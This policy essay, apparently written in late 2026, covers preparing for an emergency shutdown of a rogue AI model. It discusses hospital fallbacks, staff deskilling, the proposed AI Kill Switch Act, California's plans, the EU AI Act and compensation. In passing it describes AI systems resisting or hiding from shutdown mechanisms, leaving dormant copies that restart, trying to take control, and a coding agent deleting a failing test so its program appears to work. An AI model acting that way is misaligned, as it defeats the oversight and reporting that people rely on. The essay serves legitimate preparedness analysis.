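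That November, Stix and colleagues recommended checking before deployment whether a failure could spread to connected systems, and writing emergency plans that are easy to carry out. Governments have also begun to plan. China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). But as the advice has expanded from companies to countries, it has focused less on customers. RAND's main recommendations do not include fallbacks for them, so the 2023 paper is still more useful to a hospital.

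### What has to continue

The hospital group would start by listing every task the model does, including tasks inside other companies' products. A hospital may not know whose model its triage software uses. The group could ask each supplier which model its product uses, where that model runs, and what the product does when the model stops responding.

It would then decide how much of each task must continue. The table gives an example, which clinicians at a real hospital would have to correct.

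| Task | Time before patients are in danger | Minimum service |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency triage | Minutes | A nurse assesses every arrival using a printed protocol |
| Drug checks | Hours | A pharmacist checks the most dangerous drugs and the frailest patients |
| Summaries for the next shift | Hours | Staff hand over in person for the sickest patients |
| Letters to family doctors | Days or weeks | Urgent letters only |

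A fallback can need fewer staff if it provides only a minimum service. Suppose doctors in the group write 960 new prescriptions between midnight and eight, and a pharmacist needs three minutes to check each one by hand. Checking them all would take 48 hours of work and require six extra pharmacists. Checking only the riskiest quarter would take 12 hours, which two pharmacists could manage. The other 720 prescriptions would have to wait or go ahead unchecked, and a few would probably contain mistakes. Clinicians can make that choice more carefully in advance than on the evening of a shutdown.

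### Every fallback has a weakness

An older version of the same model is the quickest replacement, since the developer already has it and staff know how to use it, but it may share the fault. In the scenario with the irrelevant answers, the developer discovers that the model was responsible and refuses to bring back earlier versions until it has tested them for the same behavior. The hospitals' developer could have tested the older version for known faults beforehand, but not for one it discovered that evening.

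A model from another company is less likely to share the fault. But O'Brien and colleagues expect some dangerous abilities to appear in most models above a certain size, in which case several developers might have to act together. Two companies may also rent machines from the same cloud provider. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an older version and a competitor's model each have a 20% chance of being unavailable when the hospitals need them. If the causes are unrelated, the hospitals would lose both 4% of the time. But if 15 of those 20 percentage points come from the chance that responders close a cloud region both models use, they would lose both about 15% of the time.

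A competitor might also run short of capacity if thousands of customers arrived on the same night, so the group would need to reserve some by contract. The group would also have to test the second model on its own prescriptions, because two models with similar average scores can make different mistakes.

The group could avoid the shared cloud by running a downloaded model on its own computers, as Hugging Face did during its investigation. The group would then need staff and hardware to maintain the model, and nobody outside could fix a fault in it remotely. Ordinary software that looks up pairs of drugs in a fixed list is simpler and cannot go rogue. It would miss a danger that appears only in a nurse's notes, but it may be the best choice for one night.

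Pharmacists can also check prescriptions themselves, as long as enough of them are available and they still do it well.

### Do doctors get worse after using AI?

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the doctor's screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centers that introduced such a system in late 2021. For a separate trial, the AI came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction.

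Before the doctors had the AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterward, on days without AI, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of those 648 people. The doctors were experienced, each having performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and the difference remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

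Something other than the AI may still explain it. Poland suspended its screening program on January 1, 2022, which let the centers take more patients from their waiting lists. The centers did 795 colonoscopies in the earlier period and 1,382 in the later one, counting those with and without AI. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long doctors spent withdrawing the instrument, the stage at which they inspect the bowel, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the doctors were hurrying.

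*Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) adds that these centers had detection rates below the US target of 35%, so the result may not apply in the US. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed, which suggests that the doctors mostly missed less dangerous growths. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss only in the study of these centers and called the result an early signal.

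A Norwegian trial is more reassuring. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and measured how often a doctor found a polyp at least five millimeters across.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
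|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after losing the AI. The experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp were 7% lower than at the start, with an interval from 24% lower to 12% higher. In the Polish study, the odds fell by 31%. A lasting loss of that size looks unlikely for the experienced Norwegians, though the two studies counted different things. The result for the less experienced doctors is harder to interpret because some of them did few examinations in the last phase, and ordinary practice over many months could have hidden a loss of skill.

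Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so the effect may fade once the AI is gone. If so, a hospital's staff would perform worst just after a shutdown, when emergency patients are also in most danger.

The doctors in the Polish study did nearly half of their later colonoscopies without AI, so if their skill did decline, frequent practice was not enough to prevent it. The hospital group therefore could not assume that one shift a week without the model would maintain its pharmacists' skills, and would have to test them. Neither study covers staff who learned their job with AI from the beginning, and spotting a polyp is quite different from noticing a dangerous combination of drugs.

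### The three hours before midnight

With a plan ready, the group can begin switching over at nine instead of waiting for midnight. It can stop using the model for letters at once, which frees staff to help elsewhere. At ten, one hospital can start checking prescriptions by hand while the model is still available as a backup. The other eleven can follow once that hospital has found out which forms are missing and which cupboards are locked. Triage would move last, because mistakes there do harm fastest. If there were signs that the model was already misbehaving in the hospitals, the group would have to skip this sequence and stop using the model immediately.

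Somebody on duty must have the authority to start the fallback. In the scenario with the irrelevant answers, the developer's chief executive is asleep, so the head of the night security team orders the shutdown alone, as the company's written plan allows. O'Brien and colleagues also mention the cord at Toyota factories that lets any worker on the line stop production. A hospital could give its senior night nurse similar authority, since an unnecessary night of manual checking does far less harm than a late start.

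The developer should warn safety-critical customers first, explain the problem and discuss replacements. It can tell other companies and individual subscribers later, and O'Brien and colleagues think an email and a public announcement may be enough for most individuals. They count mental health apps as safety-critical, so some companies whose users are attached to a chatbot would get an early warning. But the developer can follow this order only if it has already recorded which customers are in each group. A list of billing contacts could miss hospitals, much as California's energy discount list missed people on medical equipment.

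The extra staff and transport that reciprocity requires will cost money, and so will the interruption. O'Brien and colleagues suggest refunds, service credits or payment for business losses, and want developers to settle these costs before deployment so that the expense does not discourage them from acting. They also think contracts that promise a minimum level of service should make an exception for emergencies, because otherwise a developer might restart a dangerous model to avoid breaching one. That exception could leave the hospitals paying for a fault they did not cause. A fairer contract would excuse the interruption but still make the developer pay for the extra pharmacists.

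### Turning the model back on

O'Brien and colleagues set an "extremely high bar" for bringing back a model that could cause a catastrophe, and want outside testers to help decide whether the model has met it. If the developer cannot repair the model reliably, it should not return. An adversarial system might also have left dormant copies elsewhere, and Gruetzemacher thinks these could restart when responders relax containment. The hospitals should therefore plan for a fallback that lasts weeks, even if they expect to need it for one night.

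Developers have to check that a repair has not created new problems. When Anthropic restored Fable 5, its new filter flagged more harmless coding requests than before. A similar filter in a hospital might block a question about an overdose. The hospital group could first run the repaired model alongside its pharmacists and compare their answers, acting only on the pharmacists', and then return the model to one hospital at a time. Someone would also have to review the prescriptions that nobody checked during the shutdown.

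### Has anyone rehearsed this?

In RAND's four exercises with a rogue AI, players wanted a ready plan for identifying, tracking and shutting down compromised systems. According to Smith and colleagues, the players thought the United States had not done the thinking or built the capabilities for such a plan. They also expected to depend on AI companies for expertise and on the owners of affected networks for information, so a government drill without those companies would leave out people it needs.

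Surveys give only indirect evidence of how ready businesses are for an AI shutdown. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) cites a Deloitte survey in which only one in five companies already using AI had a mature approach to governing autonomous agents, but a company could govern its agents well and still be helpless without them. It would be more informative to ask companies how long they could manage without their main model, and when they last tried. *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* (McEachran, 2026) advises organizations to have a plan because a shutdown could disrupt daily work around the world.

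The hospital group could run a drill to estimate the harm from losing the drug checks. For one night, the pharmacists at one hospital would work without seeing the model's warnings. The model would keep running, and another pharmacist would watch its warnings and step in if a patient was in danger. In the morning, the group would know how many serious problems the unaided staff had missed. Repeating the drill in different seasons and with different staff would give a rough estimate that responders could use instead of guessing.

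### Would leaders be readier to order a shutdown?

Gruetzemacher argues more broadly for preparing the whole of society, because leaders who expect a shutdown to kill large numbers of people will hesitate to order one, perhaps until it is too late. If they know that people will still have food, medicine and electricity, they are more likely to act in time. Preparation would therefore reduce the danger from the rogue system as well as the harm from stopping it. He thinks food is probably the easiest place to start, because researchers have already studied how to feed people after a catastrophe. However, he reports that no country has acted on their findings.

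This is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it. The RAND players asked for backup systems, but all four groups faced nearly the same scenario, so the exercises cannot show whether having backups would have changed their decisions. The argument also applies only to shutdowns that somebody has to authorize, because an automatic circuit breaker trips regardless of how well people have prepared.

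Gruetzemacher also thinks preparation might deter an AI system from trying to take control. A system would have less reason to try if it expected leaders to shut down the infrastructure it needs, but the threat is credible only if leaders could bear the consequences of carrying it out. This argument is much more speculative. It assumes the system plans ahead and estimates what people would do, and it doesn't apply to a malfunction. Gruetzemacher notes that a system expecting to be replaced soon might take large risks anyway.

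One objection to preparation is that officials may order a shutdown too readily if it does less harm. In the earlier worked example, a shutdown that killed 40 people broke even when the alarm had a 4.4% chance of being true. If preparation cut the deaths to 10, the shutdown would break even at 1.1%. Suppose one alarm per decade reaches 4.4% and ten reach 1.1%. Officials following the break-even rule would then order ten shutdowns per decade instead of one, and deaths from shutdowns would rise from 40 to 100.

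If the estimates were right, those extra shutdowns would still save more lives than they took, on average. But the estimates might come from drills on quiet nights with extra staff, and a real shutdown could come during a flu epidemic. Officials could guard against this by requiring evidence as strong as before to order a shutdown, so that dependent people get most of the benefit of the preparations.

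Preparation may also lead organisations to justify relying more on AI. A hospital board with a second supplier under contract might feel safe giving the model more work and employing fewer pharmacists. O'Brien and colleagues concede that in some areas, such as the decision to launch a nuclear weapon, limiting AI's role may be wiser than trusting a fallback. The hospital group could refuse to hand over any task until its staff have shown in a drill that they can do it without the model, and repeat the drill every year. It would then lose some of the savings that made the model attractive.

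### When nobody can afford to switch it off

Entrenchment can eventually make a shutdown more harmful than the rogue system, even when the alarm is certainly true. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a rogue system would kill 1,000 people and a shutdown would save 900 of them. In the model's first year, when staff can still do everything by hand, stopping it might kill four people. Ten years later, after thousands of hospitals have reorganized around it, stopping it might kill 2,000, so responders would have to leave it running even though they knew it was killing people.

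That example leaves out the fact that a system in thousands of hospitals can also do more damage than a system in twelve. Entrenchment increases both the harm from stopping the system and the harm from waiting to stop it. Responders might still be right to stop the model, but all their options would be worse than the ones they had in the first year.

People can also lose control gradually by coming to depend on AI, without any rogue system or sudden alarm. Gruetzemacher calls this "slow capture" and links it to work by Kulveit and colleagues on gradual disempowerment. In the hospitals, it might begin with a few sensible decisions, such as not replacing a night pharmacist who retires. No single decision would make the model impossible to stop, so nobody would have an obvious moment to object.

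Companies have found it easy to withdraw models that few people relied on. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew its language model Galactica after three days. O'Brien and colleagues worried in 2023 that companies would become less willing to withdraw models as customers built more on them, and that a cautious company might lose business to a less careful one. Stix and colleagues also expect economic and strategic pressure to push AI into more high-stakes uses.

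Jackson argues that resilience could be a competitive advantage. If AI accidents become common, a company or country that adopts AI later but copes better with failures could overtake an earlier adopter. The argument depends on hypothetical scenarios, and it may not persuade a hospital group's finance director, because the group would pay its extra night pharmacists every month but benefit only if the model stopped.

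## What would the law require for people who depend on the system?

A law could make hospitals and developers pay for fallbacks that neither would buy on its own. But the shutdown laws now proposed in the United States are mainly meant to ensure that somebody can stop a dangerous model. The most detailed is the *AI Kill Switch Act*, which Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced in the U.S. House on July 23, 2026. It covers systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop and earned a company at least $500 million in the previous year.

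### One bill, two standards

The bill covers both preparing for a shutdown and ordering one, and it gives the decisions on both to the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Within 90 days of enactment, and every year after that, the Secretary would issue rules on the shutdown capabilities developers must have. In an emergency, the Secretary could order a developer to use those capabilities. The provisions on rules cover dependent people much more fully than the provisions on emergency orders.

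| Issue | When writing rules | When issuing an emergency order |
|---|---|---|
| Suspending one account | Developers must be able to do it | Listed as an option |
| Shutting the whole system down | Developers must be able to do it | Listed as an option |
| Slowing the system or removing some abilities | The Secretary must consider requiring it | Not listed |
| Moving dependent operations to a backup or an earlier version | The Secretary must consider requiring it | Not listed |
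| The risk of disrupting critical infrastructure | The Secretary must consider it | Not mentioned |

The duty to consider backups is weak, because the Secretary could consider them and still leave them out of the rules. If the rules did include them, developers would need the technical ability to move the twelve hospitals to an earlier version of the model, which would be a real gain. But 90 days is very little time to work out how. CISA's voluntary shutdown standards would not be due until 180 days after enactment, so developers might have to comply three months before the standards appeared.

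An emergency order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy of such incident". This test mentions only the incident, so an official could call a full shutdown proportionate because the incident was grave and fast-moving, without considering the shutdown's effect on patients. A court might interpret "proportionate" more generously. The order "may include" the listed actions, so the Secretary could also order a move to a backup. Still, someone deciding at night under pressure is likely to choose from the list.

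The announcement *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026) describes a graduated response, from an initial slowdown to a full shutdown. The bill's text only partly supports that description, because the Secretary must consider slowdowns for the rules but is never required to order one.

### What the twelve hospitals would get

Suppose the Secretary orders the developer of the hospitals' model to shut it down at nine in the evening. The developer must, "as soon as practicable", preserve the model's weights and records, notify each operator or user where practicable, and confirm that it has carried out the order. The notice has to explain how the order might affect the recipient, but it does not have to arrive before the service stops. A developer that waited three hours for hospitals to call in pharmacists would risk a penalty of up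 to $20 million a day, so it would probably shut the model down without waiting.

Failing to notify users could bring the same penalty. But a company would not be penalized for minor violations it corrects within 30 days, and an email to the hospital group's billing contact might count as notice. A hospital that gets the model through a records vendor would depend on the vendor to pass on the notice. Patients are neither operators nor users, so the bill would not require anyone to notify them.

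Only the developer could appeal. It would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the Secretary would then have five days to answer, with silence counting as a refusal. The first answer could therefore come a week after the order, which would stay in force in the meantime. The developer would also have 60 days to ask a federal appeals court in Washington to review the order. The order would have no end date and would not need to be renewed. Even India's rules for suspending telecommunications made an urgent order lapse unless a superior soon confirmed it.

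None of these emergency provisions would apply if the developer stopped the model voluntarily, as it did in the original example. The hospitals would then have only the protections in the Secretary's rules or their own contract. This is a large gap, because voluntary shutdowns will probably be more common than ordered ones.

### When could the government give the order?

The Secretary could act after any of four kinds of incident. In the first, a system's unintended conduct kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. The other three, which need not involve any harm, are interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, concealment from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, and a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

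Read literally, that last definition could cover a coding agent that deletes a failing test so that its program appears to work. An official is unlikely to shut down a national service over that, but the bill leaves the decision to their judgment. It also sets no standard of proof to guard against false alarms, since the Secretary need only determine that an incident has occurred.

In other respects the definitions may be too narrow. Incidents during structured testing do not count, and the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face breach began inside a test of a model OpenAI had not released. The June suspension of Anthropic's models also fits the definitions poorly, because officials feared that people would misuse the models, and misuse is not one of the four kinds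 of incident. Lieu's office still presents the bill as a response to both events.

The revenue test could also exempt new products. If the $500 million must come from the particular system, a model released this year would not be covered because it earned nothing last year, even though shutting a system down early does users the least harm. The Secretary could close this gap by changing the definitions, which the bill requires CISA to update every year.

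Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that proposals for kill switches leave it "dangerously unclear" who would trigger a shutdown, what it would shut off and when it would be justified. The AI Kill Switch Act is fairly clear about who would trigger a shutdown. It is vaguer about what would be shut off, since an order could cover one account or every customer, and least clear about when a shutdown would be justified.

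The sponsors' best reply is that the government already shuts models down with even less guidance. In June, according to Lieu's office, the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law". Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) reports a related criticism that Rozenshtein made at the time: the government has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent legal framework for when to use it. A law that names a responsible official and requires some notice would be better for dependent people than another improvised order. But the bill leaves the export powers in place, so a government in a hurry could use them again and owe users nothing under the new law.

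Homeland Security is a defensible choice because its cybersecurity agency, CISA, already works with the companies that run hospitals, power grids and water systems. But the only officials the bill requires the Secretary to consult are the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, so health officials could be left out, as they were in RAND's exercises.

On the day Lieu and Moran introduced their bill, Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, called for options between those two extremes. The bill would provide some by requiring developers to be able to suspend a single account or pattern of use, which would help when the rogue activity comes from one known customer. But the bill doesn't specifically require developers to record which accounts serve hospitals and utilities, so they might be unable to spare those accounts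 in a broader stop.

### Could the switch itself be dangerous?

Some critics think the kill switch is the greater danger. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) makes this claim in its title. CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes*, an opinion piece, argues that mandatory kill switches would threaten the security of critical infrastructure.

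In 1993 the US government promoted the Clipper Chip, a device for encrypting phone calls. Government agencies would have held copies of the keys so that police with legal authority could listen in. Critics warned that anyone who stole the keys could listen too, and in 1994 a researcher found a way to defeat the part that gave the police access. A mechanism built for the government to use in emergencies may also be useful to its enemies. An attacker who gained control of a developer's kill switch could cut off thousands of hospitals at once without breaking into any of them.

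This danger is real, but the bill would add less to it than the comparison implies. The government would have held the keys under the Clipper plan, whereas under the AI Kill Switch Act it would send an order to the company, which would keep the controls. Large developers can already withdraw their models, as Anthropic did within hours in June. The bill might add pressure to make the mechanism faster and simpler, and therefore easier to misuse. A forged order would also become a plausible attack, particularly if a company expected to pay $20 million for each day it hesitated. Developers could reduce both risks by requiring two people to approve a full shutdown and by calling CISA back to confirm an order.

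Supporters argue that control makes wider use possible. "Brakes are the reason cars go fast," Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, says in Lieu's announcement. He expects companies that can shut down their agents to win customers in higher-stakes markets. If he is right, the bill would encourage more hospitals to rely on AI, which would increase the number of people a shutdown could hurt. Unlike a driver, who is in the car when it brakes, the people who order a shutdown will seldom lose a service they need.

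Lieu's office cites a poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring a guaranteed ability to shut systems down. Support for having that ability is weak evidence of how many voters would accept a shutdown that closed their local emergency department.

### California's plans

In 2024, California's legislature passed an earlier model for these proposals, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047). It would have required developers to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown" before they began training a large model. They would also have had to consider the risk that a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. That duty would have fallen on the company carrying out the shutdown, whereas the federal bill gives a similar duty only to the officials who write the rules. SB 1047 would also have created a new state agency, the Board of Frontier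 Models, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025).

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, objecting, among other things, that it applied to the largest models without considering whether they were used in high-risk settings. The same criticism applies to the AI Kill Switch Act, which selects systems by their cost and revenue. The Act would not cover a cheaper model that fifty hospitals depended on.

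Two years later, Newsom returned to the idea, as Kuang reported in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (2026). *Executive Order N-9-26* (Governor of California, 2026), which he signed on September 18, asked state agencies for recommendations on requiring a kill switch for frontier models. An independent organization would regularly verify that the switch worked. That test would show whether the model stops, but not whether a hospital ward can manage afterward. The order does not mention users or backups, and it creates no rights enforceable in court.

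The recommendations came out on November 18. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), companies would have to develop verified protocols for containing their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) reports that the state's power would apply if a company refused to act. Making the state a last resort is good for dependent people because a cooperative developer can usually stop a system more selectively than an outsider can. Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026) reports that the plan calls for several layers of intervention instead of a single switch. Companies would have to report most serious incidents within 48 hours,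 instead of the current 15 days, and imminent catastrophic risks within 24 hours.

The main proposals listed by the governor's office and Lost Coast Outpost do not include fallbacks, hearings for users or compensation. The omission is surprising because the state already has detailed rules for planned power shutoffs. Legislators could copy many of those rules into an AI shutdown law, including the duties to warn customers and to weigh the harm of an outage. The state's Office of Emergency Services, which helped develop the recommendations, should know those rules well.

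None of the recommendations is law yet. Legislators return to Sacramento on December 7, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with them to enact "real shutdown authority". The existing state law, SB 53, lets companies and members of the public report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, according to the Governor of California (2025). A hospital could use that channel to report a misbehaving model, but harm from a shutdown would not obviously qualify as a critical safety incident.

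### What the European Union requires

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, covers how a system stops in more detail. Providers of "high-risk" systems, which include software for emergency patient triage, must design them so that a person can halt them in a safe state. Providers must also make these systems resilient to faults, which they can do with backup or fail-safe plans. A triage tool that simply vanished from the nurse's screen would be hard to reconcile with these requirements. The requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them.

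If a high-risk system breaks the rules, its provider must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and inform the organizations that use it where applicable. National authorities can require the same. The act distinguishes between withdrawal, which keeps a system from reaching new customers, and recall, which takes it away from existing ones. This distinction helps dependent people because an authority worried about a slow-moving fault could stop more hospitals from adopting a system while those already using it arranged a replacement.

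For general-purpose models, such as the one the twelve hospitals rent, the Commission can ask a provider to reduce a serious risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a provider that refuses. The provider normally has a chance to respond first, unless the matter is too urgent. Hospitals and patients have no equivalent right. Anyone may complain to a national authority that a company has broken the act, but a patient harmed by a lawful recall would have no breach to complain about, so the act protects people less from a poor decision to stop a system than from a system being stopped unsafely.

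### Where the proposals stand

| Law or proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Who could order a stop | What dependent people would get |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | In the House Homeland Security Committee | Secretary of Homeland Security | Notice where practicable, and possibly backups under later rules |
| SAFE AI Act | Outline published on November 19 | Federal government | Not yet specified |
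| California's recommendations | No bill yet | State government, if the company refuses | Not yet specified |
| California's SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | Developers had to be able to stop their own models | Developers had to consider critical infrastructure |
| EU AI Act | In force, with duties applying in stages | National authorities and the European Commission | Design for a safe stop in high-risk systems |

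Lieu wants a vote on his bill before the current Congress ends in early January. Otherwise he will have to reintroduce it, but by then he will be the fourth-ranking Democrat in a House that his party controls, Broadband Breakfast reports. The SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy, would let the government stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* argues that neither this phrase nor California's "emergency" specifies what evidence an official would need. It also warns that a shutdown order is only a "paper control" if nobody has mapped its effects on dependent systems.

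Another bipartisan bill, the FRONTIER Act, could determine how far states may go beyond federal requirements. As introduced, it would have barred them from imposing new obligations on developers in areas such as audits and incident reporting. The version described in a November 19 summary would instead keep state laws that protect people more than the federal law does. The newer version is better for dependent people because a state could require fallbacks even if Congress did not.

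Senator Bernie Sanders has declared AI a national emergency, though only the president has the power to do that (Gioino, 2026, *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*). Sanders wants to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Pausing the development of new models would disrupt hospitals far less than withdrawing a model they already use.

### Who would speak for the patients?

Dependent people would have their best chance to be heard before any emergency. Federal agencies normally have to invite public comments on a proposed rule, so hospital associations could urge CISA to require backups and early warnings. Because the rules would come up for review every year, the associations could return with evidence from drills and real outages. People who use breathing equipment at home are less well organized, and people attached to an AI companion are hardly organized at all. Medicare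 already requires hospitals to have an emergency plan and rehearse it, so they have a reason to plan for the loss of an AI supplier even if Congress does nothing.

Once the Secretary has given an order, only the developer can formally petition for a change, and only once. Its interests overlap with the hospitals', since both want service restored. But the developer may be to blame for the incident and anxious to appear cooperative. It might also use its petition to argue that the whole order is a mistake, when the hospitals need only an exemption for drug checks. Congress could let critical users request such an exemption themselves and require an answer within hours. A health official authorized to speak for patients would be better still, because a hospital has little time for legal filings during an outage.

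Afterward, the Secretary would have to report to Congress on why the incident justified an order, which actions the order required, and which company received it. The report would not have to cover the effects on users, and the bill sets no deadline for it. Nonpublic information that the developer gives the Secretary would be exempt from freedom of information laws, so a hospital trying to find out whether a narrower measure would have worked might never see the evidence.

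It is uncertain whether a hospital could challenge the order in court. It could show a concrete injury, and American law generally lets people sue over federal decisions that harm them. But the bill gives a right of review only to the company, and courts sometimes infer from such a clause that nobody else may sue. In Block v. Community Nutrition Institute (1984), the Supreme Court ruled that consumers could not challenge federal milk prices because the law let dairies appeal and did not mention consumers. The justices reasoned partly that the two groups had similar interests. A hospital could reply that its interests differ from those of a developer whose model has gone rogue. Legion LegalTech, the software company that sued over the June suspension, was in a similar position to the hospital because it was a customer of the company that received the order.

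### Would anyone have to pay?

The AI Kill Switch Act provides no compensation. The US Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes for public use, but this would probably not help a hospital that lost a service. During the First World War, the government requisitioned a steel company's entire output, and a customer called Omnia lost a valuable contract to buy some of it. In 1923 the Supreme Court held that the government owed Omnia nothing, because it had taken the steel and not the contract. A hospital whose supplier had to shut down would face the same argument. Patients who sued the government for negligence would face another obstacle, because federal law generally protects officials' policy judgments from such claims.

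The hospital's contract may not help either. Many contracts excuse a supplier that cannot perform because of a government order, so an ordered shutdown could leave the hospital with less compensation than a voluntary one. When it buys the service, the hospital group should require the developer to pay for emergency staff no matter who orders a shutdown.

Injured patients might do better by suing the developer for letting the model go rogue. Courts often hold that someone who carelessly creates a danger is also responsible for injuries caused by reasonable attempts to avert it. A patient would still have to prove that the developer was careless and that the missing drug check caused the injury. Causation is difficult to prove, since even researchers struggle to attribute deaths to an outage. Businesses that lost only money would usually have a weaker claim. California's attorney general sued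 OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face breach, but that case concerns what the agents did, not the harm from stopping them.

Under a revised EU directive, people injured by defective software may soon also be able to claim compensation without proving that anyone was careless. The directive applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. A patient could argue that medical software with no safe way to stop is defective. Courts have not yet decided whether that argument works when the software stopped because an authority ordered it shut down.

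A public fund would compensate patients without requiring them to prove fault. Congress could pay for it with a small annual fee on the companies covered by the AI Kill Switch Act. The fee would be more dependable than the bill's penalties, which would otherwise go to the Treasury. A developer that obeyed every order promptly would owe no penalties, so a fund that relied on them could be empty after the kind of shutdown the bill is meant to produce.
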